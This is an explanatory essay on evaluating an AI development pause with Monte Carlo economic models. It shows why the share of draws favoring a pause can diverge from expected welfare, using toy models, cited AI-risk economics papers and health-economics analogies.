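# The share of Monte Carlo draws favoring an AI pause and the policy that maximizes expected welfare

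## What a Monte Carlo study of an AI pause computes

Economists who study advanced AI use models to weigh faster economic growth against the risk of a catastrophe, including human extinction. These models need numbers that nobody has measured, such as the probability that a very capable AI system escapes human control. Some economists therefore use the Monte Carlo method. They run a model thousands or even millions of times, with new random values for those numbers each time, and summarize the results.

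One policy that a model of this kind can assess is a pause, a period in which laboratories stop developing more capable AI systems. Pausing is under discussion in late 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists a temporary pause among the options for slowing the leading laboratories, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) works out what the United States and China would need to keep one. Suppose that an economist runs a model of a pause and finds that pausing is optimal in 20 percent of the runs. This result does not imply that governments should reject a pause, because it does not measure how much welfare a pause adds or removes in each run.

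### The inputs and the output

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents a simple model with most of the parts such a study needs. In the model, a society can use advanced AI for *T* years. During use, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a small risk δ of human extinction. Humanity therefore survives all *T* years with probability e^(−δT). Welfare is this probability multiplied by the well-being of the survivors, with extinction counted as zero.

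Society does best to keep the AI running as long as δ × *v* is no larger than *g*, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Here δ × *v* is the expected loss of life from one more year of AI, and *g* is the extra consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent a year, the loss is worth 6 percent of consumption and the gain 10 percent, so the AI should run. If the risk is 2 percent with the same growth, the loss is 12 percent and the AI should not run at all.

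In the 1 percent case, if well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption by a factor of 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of human extinction. In the 2 percent case, the best plan is not to run it at all. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", but he thinks any honest range of uncertainty includes both. Because the best plan depends so heavily on a guess about the risk, it makes sense to calculate it for many different guesses.

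A model of a pause also needs an estimate of how much risk the pause removes. In Jones's model, society stops using the AI. After a pause, development resumes, so the benefit depends on what safety researchers learn in the meantime, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of their work removes. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge has to halve the danger almost six times before the most advanced system meets a fixed limit on monthly risk. If a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, this takes at least 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and longer if productivity is lower.

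The effect of this input can also be hard to guess in advance. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models the danger of launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) as falling gradually as safety work goes on. In this model, both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and slow progress makes it nearly useless. The longest delays come from rates in between.

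A pause also forgoes growth. Gan measures this cost as the lost value of AI services to customers. One policy in the paper leaves a catastrophe probability of 8 percent, against 75 percent at full speed, and gives up 13 percent of the value of five years of services. Gan reports these figures side by side without converting one into the other, which leaves readers to make the trade themselves. A model that ranks policies by a single number has to make the conversion, using the value of life. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, uses the $10 million value that American agencies typically place on the life of an average American. This is about 180 times yearly consumption per person, so by this measure a 1 percent risk of death for everybody is as bad as losing 1.8 years of consumption each.

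The model calculates W(a, t), the welfare that results from policy *a*, such as pausing or carrying on, if the parameter values in *t* are the true ones. Here *t* is a list of values, one for each input, rather than time.

Different authors measure W differently. Bostrom counts the remaining years of life of people who are alive now, and in his simplest comparison the only uncertain parameter is *x*, the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Never launching gives people 40 more years on average. Launching now gives them 1,400 years if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, which makes the expected value (1 − x) × 1,400 years. Launching has the higher W whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. A W that counted future generations or consumption could rank the two options differently for the same *x*.

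### The simulation, step by step

A toy model of a pause is enough to show the whole procedure. It has four parameters:

- *p*, the probability of catastrophe if developers carry on;
- *r*, the fraction of that probability that a pause removes;
- *V*, the value of a life, in years of consumption;
- *k*, the growth that a pause forgoes, also in years of consumption per person.

If welfare is zero in a world with neither a pause nor a catastrophe, then

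W(carry on, t) = −pV

W(pause, t) = −(1 − r)pV − k

The net benefit of pausing, D, is the second quantity minus the first, or rpV − k. Pausing is better when D is positive. The model omits much, including rival countries and any health benefits of AI, but published models use the same steps.

The modeler begins by choosing a prior, the probability distribution from which the parameter values are drawn. Jones's paper on spending has a separate distribution for each of five inputs. The extinction risk, for example, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 percent, and the value of life anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual figure. The prior is a joint distribution, so it also covers how the parameters vary together. Jones remarks in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the worlds in which AI raises living standards the most are probably also the worlds in which it is most dangerous. If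 so, drawing growth and danger independently would produce too many worlds with one and not the other.

Next, the computer picks a value for every parameter from the prior. These values, together with the results the model produces from them, are a draw. The computer calculates W for every policy using the same values, so any difference in welfare within a draw comes from the policy alone. It repeats this many times; Jones used 10 million draws.

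In models of this type, each draw usually fixes the *probability* of catastrophe rather than simulating a history in which the catastrophe either happens or does not. W is then already an average over the two outcomes. In the toy model, for example, a draw with *p* = 10 percent always records a loss of one tenth of *V*. The spread between draws therefore comes only from uncertainty about the parameters, not from uncertainty about what will happen given those parameters.

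Here are five draws from the toy model. The parameter values are invented, although *V* stays within the range that Jones sampled.

| Draw | p | r | V | k | W(carry on) | W(pause) | D | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2 | 180 | 1.0 | −1.80 | −2.44 | −0.64 | Carry on |
| 2 | 2% | 0.1 | 120 | 0.8 | −2.40 | −2.96 | −0.56 | Carry on |
| 3 | 10% | 0.5 | 200 | 1.0 | −20.00 | −11.00 | +9.00 | Pause |
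| 4 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 240 | 1.2 | −1.20 | −1.92 | −0.72 | Carry on |
| 5 | 3% | 0.3 | 100 | 1.5 | −3.00 | −3.60 | −0.60 | Carry on |
| Mean | | | | | −5.68 | −4.38 | +1.30 | |

What remains is to summarize the table, and there are two common ways to do it.

One is to count the results for each policy in the last column. The draw-by-draw optimum is the policy that would be best if a draw's parameters were known to be true. A policy's share of draws is the percentage of draws in which it has higher welfare than every alternative. Here carrying on has a share of 80 percent and pausing has 20 percent.

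The other way to summarize the draws is to average each policy's welfare figures. This average is the policy's expected welfare, and the policy with the highest average is the expected-value-optimal one. Carrying on averages −5.68 and pausing averages −4.38, so pausing is better by 1.30 years of consumption per person on average, even though carrying on does better in four of the five draws.

### Who is choosing, and what they know

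The two summaries apply to different situations. Expected welfare applies to a planner, the economist's word for whoever decides on society's behalf. She has to pick one policy now, without knowing which row of the table describes the real world, and her choice holds whichever row it is. If she pauses, she faces every outcome in the W(pause) column, the good one and the bad ones, each with its own probability.

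Counting the draws that favor a pause amounts to imagining five planners, each of whom knows the true parameters of her own draw and chooses the best policy for it. Four continue and one pauses. The planner who has to decide today doesn't know which draw has the true parameters.

Health economists routinely face the same kind of decision and have a settled procedure for it. An agency must approve or reject a new cancer drug, often before the evidence is complete. Of the 229 cancer drug appraisals by the British agency NICE between 2011 and 2022, 158 relied on trials in which fewer than half of the patients had died, so NICE had to extrapolate how long the rest would live (Vervaart 2024, *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*).

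Vervaart's tutorial describes the standard calculation. The analyst samples the parameters, computes the net benefit of every treatment for each sample (health gained, less the health that the same money could have bought elsewhere), and averages over the samples. The optimal treatment on current information is the one with the highest average. In symbols, with the pause model's notation, the planner's problem is

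max over a of E[W(a, t)]

where E stands for the average over draws. The maximum is on the outside: average first, then choose.

The tutorial also gives a formula for an agency that chooses after a longer trial. It simulates many possible trial results, has the agency pick the best treatment given each one, and averages over them. Choosing separately for each result is correct here because the agency will see the data before it chooses. Counting the best policy in each draw also makes a separate choice each time, but it assumes the planner knows the parameters exactly, which no government will when it decides about a pause.

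### How to read the percentage

The share of draws favoring a policy is the probability, given the model and the prior, that the policy would prove best if the true parameters were known. A person who accepts the toy model and regards the five draws as equally likely and exhaustive should be 80 percent confident that a fully informed planner would carry on. It is reasonable to want to know this probability, but it does not rank the policies for a planner who doesn't know the true parameters.

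The share of draws favoring a pause also differs from the probability that the pause succeeds. Under a pause, the probability of catastrophe in the five draws is 0.8, 1.8, 5.0, 0.3 and 2.1 percent, an average of 2 percent. Humanity therefore avoids catastrophe with a probability of 98 percent if it pauses and 96.7 percent if it carries on. If success instead means lowering the risk, the pause succeeds in all five draws. The share is only 20 percent because the reduction in risk outweighs the losses from pausing in just one draw.

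The percentage is also not the probability that the model is right, because every draw uses the same equations and more draws cannot reveal what those equations omit. Gan's two papers illustrate this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a single laboratory and leaves out its foreign rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds the rival. In that model, when the rival races ahead, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leading country's own probability of catastrophe but raises the world's. If someone ran the one-laboratory model a million times and found such a limit optimal in 95 percent of draws, the remaining 5 percent would still not account for the rival.

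A share of draws can answer a question about how likely an event is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 200,000 draws of six inputs to study whether AI progress could become self-reinforcing. It reports the share of draws in which a certain ratio exceeds one, which is the paper's condition for an explosion. That share estimates the probability of an explosion, which is enough here because nobody in the model has to choose anything. Choosing between policies also depends on the size of the gains and losses, which a share of draws doesn't measure.

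Published work on AI comes close to that use but does not quite apply it to a pause. In the paper on spending, Jones writes that devoting at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reducing AI's existential risk is desirable "in most cases". The cases are his 10 million draws; he solved for the best level of spending separately in each, and it was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of them. Bostrom's abstract says that "for many parameter settings" the best course is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. His settings are combinations of initial risk and safety progress with no probabilities attached, so his "many" is a looser count than Jones's "most". *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online post that explains Jones's earlier model to lay readers, adds the option of a pause and looks for the best one under particular parameter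 values. A correction from August 2025 replaced code that had sometimes settled on the wrong optimum.

None of these works reports the percentage of draws in which a pause beats carrying on. The pause percentages used here, including the 20 percent above, are therefore illustrations, not estimates.

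## Why counting and averaging can disagree about two policies

Pausing was better in only one of the five invented draws, yet it was better on average. This can happen because the average depends on how often the pause is better, how much better it is on average in those draws, and how much worse it is on average in the others.

### Splitting the average into gains and losses

Let *p* be the share of draws that favor a pause. (The toy model used *p* for the probability of catastrophe, which is *d* from here on.) Let *G* be the average net benefit D over the draws that favor a pause, and let *L* be the average loss from pausing over the rest, written as a positive number.

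With N draws, the pause is better in pN of them, and their gains add up to pNG. The losses in the other (1 − p)N draws add up to (1 − p)NL. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives the average:

E[D] = pG − (1 − p)L

In the five draws, *p* is 0.2, *G* is 9.00 and *L* is 0.63, so E[D] = 1.80 − 0.50 = 1.30, as before.

Pausing has the higher expected welfare when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

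p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the cutoff the share has to pass. It equals 50 percent only if the average gain and the average loss are the same size. If the gain is four times the loss, the cutoff is 20 percent, and if the loss is 19 times the gain, it is 95 percent. In the five draws, the cutoff is 0.63/9.63, or 6.5 percent, and the share favoring the pause passes it at 20 percent.

Somebody who picks the policy favored by most draws uses a cutoff of 50 percent regardless of *G* and *L*. Counting and averaging therefore disagree when *p* lies between 50 percent and *L*/(*L* + *G*), and agree otherwise.

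Doctors use the same formula when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5 percent threshold, which means a patient should be treated if the risk of disease is 5 percent or more. This threshold makes sense if leaving the disease untreated would be 19 times worse than treating a healthy person. A doctor who treated only patients who were more likely than not to have the disease would withhold treatment from many people who should have it.

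The medical case is simpler in that the harms of a missed disease and of a needless treatment are settled before anybody estimates a particular patient's risk. In a simulation, *p*, *G* and *L* all come from the same draws, so a new prior changes all three, and an economist has to recalculate the cutoff for each prior.

So two policies with the same share of favorable draws can also deserve opposite verdicts. Bilcke and Beutels (2022), in *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty*, give an example with an existing treatment and two new ones, A and B. The figures below are each new treatment's net benefit relative to the existing one, in euros, with health converted to money at a fixed price.

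| Draw | A compared with existing | B compared with existing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −38,400 | −38,500 |
| 2 | +1,950 | +1,900 |
| 3 | +2,300 | +36,200 |
| 4 | +28,200 | +1,700 |
| Mean | −1,488 | +325 |

Each new treatment beats the existing one in three draws out of four. A is nevertheless worse than the existing treatment on average, and B is better. The formula gives a cutoff of 78 percent for A and 74 percent for B, so a share of 75 percent is too low for A and just high enough for B. (Ranking all three treatments at once brings further complications, which do not arise with two.)

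### Example A: a rare, large danger

Suppose that a pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fifth and costs half a year of consumption per person. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the figure that Jones uses, then

D = 0.2 × 180 × d − 0.5 = 36d − 0.5

Pausing is better whenever *d* is above 0.5/36, or about 1.4 percent. Now suppose that the prior allows three values of *d*:

| d | Share of draws | D | Contribution to E[D] |
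|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 60% | −0.428 | −0.257 |
| 1% | 20% | −0.140 | −0.028 |
| 10% | 20% | +3.100 | +0.620 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.335 |

The pause is better in 20 percent of draws. It gains an average of 3.1 years of consumption in those draws and loses an average of 0.356 years in the others. With these averages, pausing maximizes expected welfare if it is better in more than about 10 percent of draws. Its expected gain here is 0.335 years, so a government that followed the majority of draws and did not pause would give up about four months of consumption per person, on average.

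This result also follows from the average *d* alone. D increases linearly with *d*, so the average of D equals D at the average *d*. The average *d* is 2.32 percent, which is above 1.4 percent, so the pause is better on average. The count depends only on whether *d* is above 1.4 percent in each draw, so a draw with a 10 percent danger adds one, the same as a draw with a 1.5 percent danger.

All the figures here except the 180 are invented, and E[D] depends heavily on the assumption that the pause removes one-fifth of the danger. That fraction depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan treats as unknown and which may vary between draws. The research could plausibly be least productive in the worlds where AI is most dangerous. If the pause removes only 5 percent of the danger in the draws with *d* at 10 percent, D in those draws falls from +3.1 to +0.4 and E[D] falls to −0.205,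 but the share of draws favoring a pause is still 20 percent. The pause has to remove at least 11 percent of the danger in those draws to raise expected welfare.

Two economists could therefore agree that a pause is better in 20 percent of draws but disagree about whether to have one. They would need to settle how much a pause helps when the danger is high.

A pause can be optimal even when far fewer than 20 percent of draws favor it. Suppose a planner gives a 2 percent probability to Gan's scenario, with its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and thinks there is no danger otherwise. If a pause still removes a fifth of the danger, D is +26.5 in 2 percent of draws and −0.5 in the rest. The average is +0.04, just in favor of pausing. Some people would see this as a reason not to maximize expected value when small probabilities carry so much weight, but that objection is to the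 decision rule and doesn't change the arithmetic.

### Example B: a rare, large cost

A rare, large outcome can also favor continuing AI development. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes predictions about AI ranging from human extinction to unprecedented growth and abundance. Jones reports a finding from his earlier work, which he calls surprising, that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. A pause would delay these benefits.

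Keep *d* at 1 percent in every draw and let the pause remove a fifth of it, as before. The pause is then worth 0.2 × 180 × 0.01 = 0.36 years of consumption. This time the cost varies. It is 0.1 years in 80 percent of draws, where AI is only modestly useful, and 5 years in the other 20 percent, where the pause delays something enormous. The net benefit D is +0.26 in 80 percent of draws and −4.64 in 20 percent, so

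E[D] = 0.8 × 0.26 − 0.2 × 4.64 = −0.72

The pause is better in 80 percent of draws but worse on average. Its average gain when it is better is 0.26 and its average loss when it is worse is 4.64, so it would have to be better in about 95 percent of draws to have the higher expected welfare. A government that chose the pause because it is optimal in 80 percent of draws would therefore choose the policy with lower expected welfare.

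If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, losing five years of consumption to a pause is as bad as a 2.8 percent risk of death for everybody. A pause would do this much harm if 2.8 percent of people died while it lasted from illnesses that the AI would have cured, counting each death at the average value of a life. This is a lot to expect of AI, but it is the sort of outcome that people who oppose a pause have in mind.

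Counting draws errs in opposite directions in Examples A and B, so it has no inherent bias toward or against pausing. It gives too little weight to rare, large effects, and the prior determines whether those come from the catastrophe or the cure.

### The median and the mean

The median of D is its value in the middle draw when the draws are ordered from lowest D to highest. If the pause is better in more than half of the draws, the middle draw is one of them, so the median is positive. If the pause is worse in more than half, the median is negative. A majority of draws therefore gives the sign of the median of D, while comparing expected welfare gives the sign of its mean.

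| | Median of D | Mean of D |
|---|---|---|
| Five draws | −0.60 | +1.30 |
| Example A | −0.428 | +0.335 |
| Example B | +0.26 | −0.72 |

The median does not depend on the size of extreme outcomes. If *d* in the worst draws of Example A were 50 percent instead of 10 percent, the mean of D would rise from 0.335 to about 3.2, but the median would stay at −0.428.

Estimates of the danger from AI seem to have this lopsided shape. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the mean estimates were above 10 percent. A planner who gave every respondent equal weight, and whose D was a straight line in *d* as in Example A, would need the mean rather than the median, because her expected welfare also depends on the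 researchers who think the danger is far higher than the typical researcher does.

Health economists meet the same problem when they read acceptability curves. Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, explain that in a simulation the curve is the proportion of simulated points at which a treatment is cost-effective, for each price that society might put on health. An economist can draw one for Example A by varying *V*, the value of a life in years of consumption. D is then 0.2 × V × d − 0.5, and the share of draws favoring a pause changes as follows:

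| Value of a life (years of consumption) | Share of draws favoring a pause |
|---|---|
| Below 25 | 0% |
| 25 to 250 | 20% |
| 250 to 1,250 | 40% |
| Above 1,250 | 100% |

The share of draws favoring a pause reaches 50 percent when *V*, the value of life, is 1,250 years. But the pause has higher expected welfare once *V* exceeds 108 years, where 0.2 × V × 2.32 percent equals the loss of 0.5. The 50 percent threshold is almost 12 times as high as the expected-welfare threshold.

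This mistake appears in published work. *Cost-effectiveness of medical interventions to prevent cardiovascular disease*, a study of Tanzania, states in a note for readers unfamiliar with the curves that the price at which a treatment has a 50 percent probability of being optimal corresponds to its mean cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost per unit of extra health. With two options, this is true only if the median and mean net benefit reach zero at the same price. Bilcke and Beutels also criticize guidelines from the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the British government on vaccines, for defining the cost-effective option as the one with the highest probability of being cost-effective. One drawback of the curves listed in *hesim* (2021), a software package for simulations of this kind, is that this probability cannot determine the optimal treatment.

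Fenwick and colleagues still want analysts to draw the curves, because they can estimate the value of more research from the probability that a decision is wrong and the loss if it is.

### When the two agree

If one policy is better in every draw, it is also better on average. Counting and averaging also agree when D is symmetric, meaning that values a given distance above the mean are as likely as values the same distance below it. The mean and the median are then equal, so they have the same sign. Bilcke and Beutels make this the one exception to their warning, saying that an analyst can identify the best option from the acceptability curves when the outcome is symmetric.

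The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is symmetric. If D is normal with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the share of draws favoring a pause is

p = Φ(μ/s)

Φ(z) is the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), the probability that a normal variable falls below its mean plus z standard deviations. Φ(0) is 50 percent, so *p* is above 50 percent exactly when μ is positive.

The cutoff L/(L + G) doesn't stay at 50 percent in this case. If the mean is one standard deviation above zero, the pause is better in 84 percent of draws, and the cutoff is only 29 percent because the pause's gains are larger on average than its losses. The share and the cutoff both equal 50 percent when the mean is zero, and they move in opposite directions as the mean changes. The share is therefore above the cutoff exactly when it is above 50 percent.

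With three or more policies, counting and averaging can disagree even when the distributions are normal. *Optimal Cost Effectiveness Decisions* contains cases in which the option with the highest expected value never has the highest probability of being best.

Counting and averaging must agree about two policies if the mean of D is more than one standard deviation from zero. This holds for any distribution, because Cantelli's inequality then implies that more than half of the draws lie on the same side of zero as the mean. The mean of D is only 0.24 standard deviations from zero in Example A and 0.37 in Example B.

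D can be skewed even when every input is symmetric. Suppose the toy model draws independently from three of Jones's uniform distributions, which are symmetric: *d* between 0 and 2 percent, the fraction of danger that a pause removes between 0 and 1, and the value of life between 90 and 270 years of consumption. The benefit of the pause is the product of the three. Its mean is 0.90 years of consumption, but its median is only about 0.63, because the product is large only when all three inputs are fairly large. If the pause costs 0.75 years of consumption, it is better in about 45 percent of draws but better on average by 0.15 years.

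The disagreement here is mild because Jones's ranges are fairly narrow. For example, they cap *d* at 2 percent. Wider ranges increase the gap between the mean and the median, and in one standard case there is an exact formula for its size.

### A lognormal danger and a fixed cost

A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. The distribution suits positive quantities that are uncertain by a multiple, such as a risk that might be ten times higher or lower than the best guess. Models that multiply many independent, uncertain inputs also tend to produce roughly lognormal results, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends toward a normal distribution.

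Let the danger *d* be lognormal with median *m*, and let σ be the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. A change of one standard deviation in that logarithm multiplies or divides *d* by 2.7 when σ is 1, by 7.4 when σ is 2, and by 20 when σ is 3. The net benefit of the pause is *D* = *Bd* − *k*, where *B* is the value of the pause per unit of danger (36 in Example A) and *k* is the fixed loss from pausing.

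The pause is better in a draw if *d* is above k/B. Taking logarithms, the share of draws in which this happens is

p = Φ( ln(mB/k) / σ )

For the planner, what matters is the mean of *d*, which for a lognormal variable is m × e^(σ²/2). She is indifferent between pausing and carrying on when B times this mean equals *k*, and this happens when ln(mB/k) = −σ²/2. Putting this into the formula for the share gives

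p = Φ(−σ/2)

The share of draws at which the planner is indifferent depends only on how uncertain she is, not on the median danger, the cost or the value of life. It is 31 percent when σ is 1, 16 percent when σ is 2 and 7 percent when σ is 3. If the pause is better in more than this share of draws, it has the higher expected welfare.

This share is the value at which *p* equals L/(L + G). Suppose the median danger is 0.5 percent, σ is 2 and the cost is half a year of consumption, as in Example A. The pause is better in 30 percent of draws and the cutoff L/(L + G) is about 9 percent, so the pause is well ahead on expected welfare. As the cost rises, fewer draws favor the pause, and the cutoff rises because the pause's gains shrink and its losses grow. At a cost of 1.33 years of consumption, both are 16 percent.

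A lognormal distribution is a flawed model of a probability because it can produce values above 1. With a median of 0.5 percent and σ of 2, about 0.4 percent of draws exceed 1, and they supply around a quarter of the mean, which is 3.7 percent. If the economist sets these draws equal to 1, the mean falls to about 3.1 percent. If she redraws them until they are at most 1, it falls to about 2.8 percent. Either change has almost no effect on the share of draws favoring a pause.

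The table sets impossible draws equal to 1 and keeps the median danger at 0.5 percent and the cost at 0.5 years.

| σ | Middle 90% of draws for d | Mean of d | Share at which the planner is indifferent | Share favoring a pause | E[D] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% to 2.6% | 0.8% | 31% | 15% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02% to 13% | 3.1% | 18% | 30% | +0.63 |
| 3 | 0.004% to 70% | 8.8% | 17% | 37% | +2.65 |

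The ceiling on *d* hardly affects the indifference share when σ is 1 or 2, but raises it from 7 percent to 17 percent when σ is 3. Without the ceiling, the mean danger in that row would be 45 percent, which nobody with a median of 0.5 percent is likely to believe. The simple formula therefore works well when the uncertainty is moderate or the median danger is tiny, but it exaggerates the case for a pause when the uncertainty is extreme.

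In all three rows, most draws favor carrying on because the median danger is too low to justify a pause. Carrying on maximizes expected welfare in the first row, but pausing does in the other two. In this model, greater uncertainty about the danger strengthens the case for a pause when the median stays the same. This result does not extend to other kinds of uncertainty.

A smoother version of Example B keeps the benefit of the pause fixed and makes its cost lognormal. The same derivation then gives an indifference share of Φ(σ/2), so the pause raises expected welfare only if it is better in more than 69, 84 or 93 percent of draws, for σ of 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

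In practice, both sides are uncertain. Suppose that the benefit and the cost are both lognormal and independent, with σ_b for the benefit and σ_c for the cost. The indifference share is then

Φ( (σ_c² − σ_b²) / (2√(σ_b² + σ_c²)) )

The indifference share is 50 percent when the two spreads are equal, so a majority of draws again favors the policy with higher expected welfare. With σ_b of 2 and σ_c of 1, it is 25 percent. These figures assume that benefit and cost are independent. If Jones is right that growth and danger tend to go together, they are not, because a pause would have a large benefit and a large cost in the same worlds. If the logarithms of benefit and cost have a correlation of 0.5, the indifference share falls from 25 percent to 19 percent. With equal spreads, it stays at 50 percent whatever the correlation.

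## What changes with three or more policies

In the euro example from Bilcke and Beutels, the table compared each new treatment with the existing one separately. In a ranking of all three, A is best in two of the four draws, while B and the existing treatment are each best in one. A therefore has the largest share of draws, 50 percent, but the lowest average, at −€1,488, against zero for the existing treatment and +€325 for B.

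With two policies, the one that is better on average has to be better in at least one draw, since otherwise its average couldn't be higher. But with three or more, the policy with the highest expected welfare can come second in every draw. Studies of a pause will often face this problem, since a government that wants a pause also has to decide how long it should last.

### A compromise that is seldom best

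Suppose the choice is between no pause, a short pause and a long pause, and the draws fall into three groups. The welfare figures are invented.

| Proportion of draws | Carry on | Short pause | Long pause | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10 | 8 | 0 | Carry on |
| 45% | 0 | 8 | 10 | Long pause |
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 6 | Short pause |
| Share of draws | 45% | 10% | 45% | |
| Expected welfare | 5.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 | |

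In the top row, AI is fairly safe and a long delay loses most of its benefits. In the second row, AI is so dangerous that carrying on is a disaster. A planner who doesn't know which case she is in should choose the short pause, which is 2 points worse than the best policy in both cases. Its average shortfall is 1.8 points, compared with 4.8 for each of the other policies, even though it is the best policy in by far the smallest share of draws.

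The cutoff L/(L + G) still works for any two of these policies. The short pause is better than carrying on in 55 percent of draws, with an average gain of 7.1 and an average loss of 2, so it needs to be better in only 22 percent to have higher expected welfare. The figures are the same when the short pause is compared with the long one.

Comparing policies in pairs and following the majority of draws also selects the short pause here, but only because of the last 10 percent of draws. If those draws looked like the top row, carrying on would be better than each of the other policies in 55 percent of draws, so the pairwise method would select it. The short pause would be best in none of the draws but would still have the highest expected welfare, at 8, against 5.5 for carrying on and 4.5 for the long pause.

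Whether a real short pause resembles the one in the table depends on how much of the benefit arrives early. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge has to halve the danger almost six times, which gives some reason to think much of the benefit might come early. Each halving removes half as much danger as the one before. If six halvings came at a steady pace, a pause half as long as the full one would have time for three and would remove 87.5 percent of the danger, against 98.4 percent for the full pause. But the pace may not be steady. If researchers spend the first year building tools that reduce the danger only in the second, a short pause forgoes growth and achieves very little.

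### Splitting one policy into several

Suppose an economist compares a 12-month pause with no pause and finds the pause better in 60 percent of draws. A colleague suggests adding 11-month and 13-month pauses to the comparison.

| Proportion of draws | Carry on | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 9.9 | 10 | 9.9 |
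| 20% | 4 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Share of draws | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected welfare | 6.40 | 7.54 | 7.56 | 7.54 |

The largest share of draws now favors carrying on, although the welfare of carrying on and of the 12-month pause is the same in every draw as before. The 12-month pause's share has fallen from 60 to 20 percent because two near-copies of it are slightly better in some of the draws it used to win. Elections have the same problem when two similar candidates split their supporters and a third candidate comes first.

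Expected welfare doesn't have this problem, because a policy's average depends only on its own column. Adding options can reveal a better policy, but it can't change the order of the existing ones.

The economist could even offer a separate pause for every day of the year, leaving each with a tiny share. With a continuous choice, such as a level of spending, almost every option has a share near zero. Splitting can also favor a pause. If the economist divides "carry on" into versions that differ only in how laboratories report accidents, each version takes part of the 40 percent. A share of draws therefore means little without the full list of policies compared.

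Adding together the shares of similar policies brings pausing back to 60 percent, but it does not reliably identify the best policy. The 60 percent is the probability that *some* pause is best, whereas a planner has to choose a particular length. Suppose a pause of the wrong length is worth 0 rather than 9.8 or 9.9 in the last three groups of draws. Some pause is still best in 60 percent of draws, but each pause has an expected welfare of only 3.6, compared with 6.4 for carrying on.

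Medical studies often compare many similar options. *Cost-effectiveness in diagnosis of stable angina patients* compares strategies for diagnosing a type of chest pain, most of which combine a few of the same scans. If society will pay between £15,000 and £22,000 for a correct diagnosis, one strategy is the most likely to be the best value, but it is very uncertain whether it actually is. The paper attributes this uncertainty to the number of reasonable alternatives in the comparison. Deleting a few similar strategies would remove some of it without any new information about the patients.

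### Cycles in pairwise comparisons

An economist might try to avoid splitting by comparing only two policies at a time and looking for one that is better than each of the others in most draws. Sometimes no such policy exists. Here are three equally likely draws:

| Draw | Carry on | Short pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |

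Carrying on is better than the short pause in draws 1 and 3, the short pause is better than the long pause in draws 1 and 2, and the long pause is better than carrying on in draws 2 and 3. So each policy is worse than one of the others in two-thirds of draws. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in the 18th century.

If a committee compared the policies in pairs and dropped the worse one each time, the result would depend on the order, so whoever set the order could choose the policy. If the committee started with carrying on and the short pause, it would drop the short pause and end with the long one. If it started with the two pauses, it would end with carrying on.

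The three policies have the same average, so a planner who maximizes expected welfare is indifferent between them. But if the long pause is worth 6 instead of 3 in draw 3, its average rises to 3 and it becomes the best choice. The pairwise comparisons don't change, so the cycle remains. Averages can't form a cycle, because if one number is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third.

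The cycle depends on draw 3, where the short pause is worse than both carrying on and the long pause. This could happen if safety research takes a long time to produce anything useful. No cycle can occur if every draw has an ideal pause length and welfare falls steadily as the pause gets longer or shorter than that. The economist Duncan Black proved this for committee votes in 1948. The median of the ideal lengths then beats every other length in pairwise comparisons.

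The median length may still be the wrong choice. Suppose welfare falls with the square of the distance from the ideal length, at the same rate in every draw. The length with the highest expected welfare is then the mean of the ideal lengths. If the ideal is no pause in 60 percent of draws and 30 months in the other 40 percent, the median is no pause and the mean is 12 months. A 12-month pause isn't ideal in any draw, but its expected loss is 40 percent smaller than that of no pause.

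### The acceptability frontier

Health economists ran into these difficulties as they began to compare more treatments. Ben van Hout and three colleagues introduced the acceptability curve in 1994, according to *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019), a short history from OHE, a British research organization. Extensions to more than two treatments came later. Analysts comparing several treatments draw one curve for each, and at any given price for health the curves add up to 100 percent. The treatment with the highest curve may not be the one with the highest expected net benefit.

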